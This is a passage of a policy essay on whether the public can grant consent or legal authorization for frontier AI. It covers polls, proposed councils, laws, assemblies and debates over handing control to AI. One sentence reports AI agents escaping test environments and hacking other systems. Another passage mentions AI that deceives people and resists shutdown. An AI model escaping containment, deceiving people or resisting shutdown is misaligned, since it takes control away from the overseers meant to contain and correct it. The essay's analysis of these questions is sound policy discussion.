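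It is much harder to say who would grant a social license for a risk to humanity than for a mine. Even with mines, people dispute whether distant campaigners count as well as local residents. A global risk affects everyone, but most of the polls above cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Opinion elsewhere may be more favourable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports an international survey in which 59% of respondents thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's American poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The questions differ, but the results give no reason to think that humanity has a single view that could amount to a license.

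Withdrawing the license would be harder still. A town that turns away a data centre protects its water supply but remains exposed to any AI catastrophe, because the company can train the same model elsewhere. If many places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow development. But companies might respond by building where objectors have less power, much as governments tested nuclear weapons in their colonies. A town can close a mine after the first serious spill, but people may have no chance to withdraw their acceptance of an AI system after it causes a catastrophe.

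The townspeople could ask for the results of tests on their water, but the public has no comparable evidence about frontier AI. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few people claimed to know a lot even about data centres, which they can see. Most Americans do seem aware that AI might be dangerous, since 73% in Quinnipiac's poll were very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. But experts disagree enormously about the size of that danger, and people can knowingly accept such an uncertain risk only if someone explains the uncertainty and asks them.

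They may also be accepting something else. Imagine that an AI company promises a town quiet cooling fans, recycled water and $5 million a year for its schools. IHRB recommends making such promises enforceable through community benefit agreements, so the company signs one, and the town approves the data centre. The company then trains a model there that has a 1% chance of killing everyone, or 80 million expected deaths. The company has kept its promises and the town's acceptance is genuine, but the town agreed to host a data centre without agreeing to that risk. Another town might refuse a data centre that only stores hospital records and endangers nobody. Local acceptance is therefore a poor guide to whether people accept the risk of a catastrophe.

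### A council to choose a model's values

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, thinks the AI companies' social license is already under strain and suggests a way to strengthen it. Developers such as Anthropic write documents, called constitutions, that set out the values they train their models to follow. Frazier would give the public a say in these through a People's AI Constitution Council:

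- **Members:** 100 randomly selected people from across the United States would serve for two years, after three months of training.
- **Choices:** they would select three constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organizations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures.
- **Testing:** a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate models trained under each constitution but would not choose between them.
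- **Incentive:** developers could ignore the council, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required an approved constitution.

This would be clearly better than inferring acceptance from silence, because the members would study the question and ignoring their answer would cost a company money. Random selection should also avoid the low turnout that, as Frazier recalls, ruined Facebook's attempt to let users vote on its policies. Letting the public submit constitutions partly addresses Hansson's objection to asking people to approve a finished proposal.

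But the council would choose a model's values, not decide whether anyone should build the model. Frazier considers constitutions very effective with today's models. If they worked less well with a more capable one, the public would still face a dangerous model even though the council had approved a good constitution. The members would also all be Americans, so they could reasonably set conditions for their own government's contracts but could not accept a risk on behalf of people in Kenya.

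### What refusal can do

A social license has practical value because institutions risk losing it. The Saami Council had no legal power to stop Harvard's balloon, but its objection persuaded the people who did. Protests against data centres have spread to dozens of American states, and Annenberg reports that New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones. A company that expects such delays has good reason to listen to people before it starts building. Refusal can also put a subject on the political agenda when legislators would rather avoid it, as protests against fallout did.

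Residents can refuse a data centre on their own behalf, without speaking for everyone, and the company must then look elsewhere or change its plans. But a company that claims a license to endanger humanity needs the consent of everyone exposed, or authorization from a body entitled to decide for them, rather than just the support of the people it happened to ask.

Better polling would not fill that gap. Even if 90% of the world's people told pollsters they trusted AI companies, they would be expressing an opinion without knowing that anyone would treat it as permission. Polls on whether anyone should build superintelligence at all are more relevant, but answering a pollster is still not the same as voting.

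## Laws, votes and assemblies: could the public authorize frontier AI?

Legislators can give permission that poll respondents cannot, and some campaigners want AI companies to stop until the public has agreed to what they are building. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

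### Whose buy-in?

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Frank Wilczek, who helped review the dangers of Brookhaven's collider, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. Because the signatories chose to sign, they are not a representative sample of the public, however many there are.

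The drafters didn't specify which country's public has to buy in, how large a majority counts as strong, or who decides when the condition is met. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, said that it had asked humanity whether this was OK and that AI developers never had, but the institute had asked only 2,000 Americans.

"Buy-in" sounds more like acceptance than authorization. But a company would need government approval before going ahead, because only governments could impose the prohibition and they would also have to lift it. At present, a company can go ahead unless someone forbids it.

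Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the early objections. Dean Ball, who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thought that enforcing the prohibition everywhere would take a global body with almost unchecked power. He also didn't see how safety research could continue if nobody could build a system until someone had shown it was safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. He has a point, because a country can protect its own children by banning child labour whatever its neighbours do, but banning superintelligence at home doesn't protect it from systems built elsewhere. This practical difficulty is serious, but it does not give developers the right to proceed.

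One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, ever met these conditions. That is probably true, but few inventors of earlier technologies thought their inventions had a sizeable chance of killing everyone.

### What 2,000 Americans said

The institute's poll is unusual in asking whether anyone should build superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

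Of those surveyed, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Together these make up the 64% that campaigners quote. The pollster classed 16% as ambiguous, and another 16% wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The 95% of Americans who Tegmark says don't want a race to superintelligence therefore include some people who would let companies carry on much as they do now.

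The answers also depend on what else people have in mind. About two-thirds thought that solving the major problems of science was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and about two-thirds thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to, so many must have agreed with both. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop it, respondents favoured international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies over AI companies, which came fourth. This doesn't necessarily mean that respondents wanted to make the decision themselves.

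Polls about AI in general are a poor substitute. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", but it included no question about which boundaries they meant.

### Laws that ask companies to explain themselves

Europe has gone furthest towards public control. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An elected parliament and 27 governments passed the AI Act, so these powers have a democratic basis, at least for the EU's 450 million people.

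The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but legislators did not specify in it what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable. The Act's accompanying code of practice asks each company that signs it to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can dispute a company's criteria or its justification, which is a real check, but it may be harder to apply before a model goes on sale. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents escaped from both companies' test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

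California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk to include incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law, then signed it in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027.

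These definitions specify how bad a harm must be, but not how likely. A developer that openly accepted a 1% chance of killing everyone and followed its own published procedures would be hard to fault under the Californian law. Disclosure is still valuable: Kent was able to find mistakes in Brookhaven's review because it was published. But a legislature does not approve a risk by ordering a company to publish it.

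The U.S. government has asked for even less. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on which Congress did not vote. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation, although the document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The administration has also proposed a law that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

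### Companies that ask for limits

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea.

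In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14, as Parekh noted in *AI* (2026). States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

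David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. He had already objected to a bill that Anthropic drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training would eventually cover much smaller firms. Compliance would cost those firms proportionately more, and a compulsory wait could make it harder for rivals to overtake the leading company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

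However, Amodei's plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training and expose the company to lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for either. Congress can reasonably adopt a good rule even if a self-interested company suggested it. The greater danger is that the company also supplies the definitions, the thresholds and most of the expert advice, so that legislators approve a level of risk they never really examined.

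OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement might make everyone safer, but the companies would be giving one another permission.

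### Did voters decide anything in November?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterm elections. AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. People who chose a candidate because of their electricity bills were not expressing a view on extinction.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI as an issue did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though industry-funded campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute donates to its publisher, so it had no obvious reason to play down the issue's influence.

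The new Congress doesn't need a special mandate to regulate AI, since winning an election gives legislators the right to make laws, though Trump could veto whatever they pass. The election fell well short of the informed vote on AI risk that Häggström had in mind, so neither a company nor its critics can cite the result as the public's answer on how much catastrophic risk to take.

### Asking people how AI should behave

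Developers and governments have also tried asking people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most popular statements into a constitution that overlapped by about half with the company's own. It then trained an experimental model on the public version. The model was as capable as one trained on the company's version and showed less social bias.

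| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams with $100,000 each to test their own methods | Rules for AI behaviour | OpenAI set up a team to gather public input |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 people chosen to resemble American adults | Rules for a chatbot | An experimental model; later, one principle on disability in Claude's constitution |
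| Meta's community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should advise people | Advice to Meta |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 randomly selected residents | AI's role in Europe | Advice to Belgium's EU presidency |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 people a round, from more than 60 countries, recruited online | Hopes, fears and uses of AI | Published findings |
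| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | How its models should behave | Some changes to its written rules |

These exercises suggest that ordinary people can give sensible advice about AI. But the developers had already decided on their own to build their models, and asked participants only how the models should behave. Hansson's complaint about finished proposals applies here. Frazier's proposed council on AI constitutions would have more power than any of these groups, but it wouldn't decide whether to build the models either.

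An assembly could consider whether anyone should build frontier AI. Suppose organizers chose 1,000 people by lottery from the whole world. India would have about 178 members, China about 172, the United States about 42 and Kenya about seven. If everyone chosen took part, the assembly's vote would usually fall within about three percentage points of how the whole world would vote after hearing the same evidence. Organizers could ask members what chance of extinction, if any, they would accept, for which benefits, and with what guarantee of sharing in them. In 2021, a smaller assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, met online to discuss climate change and sent its conclusions to that year's UN climate summit.

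A well-chosen sample would still lack authority, because nobody has agreed to let 1,000 strangers decide for them. Governments could give the assembly some authority by promising in advance to block a development for as long as the assembly objected. That would resemble Ekeli's plan to let a minority of legislators delay a bill for the sake of later generations. Without such a promise, the assembly would be another consultation that a developer could ignore.

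### The United Nations and the great powers

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first dialogue scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel is to summarize research without prescribing policy, much as UNSCEAR did for fallout, which could help governments that have no AI laboratories. Every government can speak in the dialogue. But neither body can stop a developer, and both cover only civilian AI. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

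The United States and China could do much more to control frontier AI by agreeing between themselves, but they would speak for few of the people at risk:

(342 million + 1,410 million) ÷ 8,200 million = about 21%

The agreement would leave out 79% of humanity, or about 73% if the European Union joined. China's government also did not win its authority in a competitive election.

Other countries' lack of a say matters less if the great powers agree to stop. Two governments that both refuse to build superintelligence do not expose Kenya to a catastrophe, although they may delay treatments that Kenyans need. Similarly, three governments negotiated the 1963 test ban, and most others welcomed it. If the two governments instead agreed to build superintelligence at a speed that suited them both, they would impose a risk on everyone else that their agreement could not authorize.

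### The case against asking

The public may know too little to decide. In Bryson Gillette's poll, fewer than half of respondents could correctly say whether AI can deceive people. But the respondents who knew most about AI's abilities were the most wary. Among high scorers on a 16-question test, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, which people who already worry about AI are more likely to believe. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development.

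Expertise settles only part of the question of whether to authorize frontier AI. An engineer may estimate the chance of a catastrophe better than a farmer can, but is no better qualified to say what chance the farmer should accept in exchange for a longer life or a richer country. Legislators already make such judgments about medicines and nuclear power with the help of experts.

Public institutions may also be too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Their slowness is a good argument against a parliamentary vote on every model, but legislators could limit the total risk and leave a regulator to apply the limit. If they accepted Aaronson's 2%, for example, the regulator could divide it among the releases it expected. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk precisely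 enough for this, so the regulator would often have to refuse permission or rely on rough judgment. Slow institutions endanger people mainly because companies can continue while legislators deliberate. If developers needed permission first, delay would harm them and the people their products might have helped. This harm could be large, for the reasons Bostrom gives, and legislators would be accountable for it.

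The hardest objection concerns authoritarian rivals. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If the United States waited for its voters' approval while China went ahead, people everywhere might end up living with a superintelligence built by the Chinese government. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a research group. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the group thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Their lead gives them some room to slow down, though Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many more years than the lead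 allows.

The plan might fail, but it shows that a government can take rivals seriously and still seek authorization. Congress has voted on wars against enemies more dangerous than a competing laboratory. A real emergency could excuse a government for acting before it had asked everyone, as it might excuse the company with a week to deflect an asteroid. The government would still need to show that there was no time to ask and that negotiation had failed.

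### Could a public vote to hand over control?

In late November 2026 the leaders of AI companies disagreed about whether humanity should let superintelligent systems make decisions for it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Amodei had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover "a terrible idea".

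Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks are compatible with his reply if turning over a life-critical decision means something like letting a machine drive.

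The executives disagreed less than their quarrel suggested, but they had raised a question that a vote might not settle. Raz's view that authority comes from results seems at first to support giving AI authority, because an AI might direct people better than they could direct themselves. But Raz allowed an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and how a society governs itself is plausibly one of them. Christiano's account gives AI authority less support, because on his view citizens owe obedience to a result that treated them as equals, and an AI's superior judgment doesn't treat them as equals.

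A public can clearly authorize some delegation. If voters allow driverless taxis and the taxis turn out to be dangerous, the next government can ban them. A vote to give an AI permanent control over the government would be different, because later elections would no longer decide who governs and no majority could reverse the decision. Even a unanimous vote would bind people who had not taken part in it, including everyone born later. Constitutions also bind later generations, but those generations can amend them or, at worst, overthrow them.

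The harder case is a handover that nobody votes on. In *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026), Ball describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take charge, which he says people share because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone building AI at a large company who expected a benevolent machine to rule humanity but said he would prefer a different outcome. Each step towards a handover might be reasonable and easy to reverse at the time. A hospital might let a model choose treatments, then a ministry might let one draft its budget, and after some years nobody could do the work without them. To keep the choice open, a legislature would have to check, before approving each new use, that people could still take the job back.
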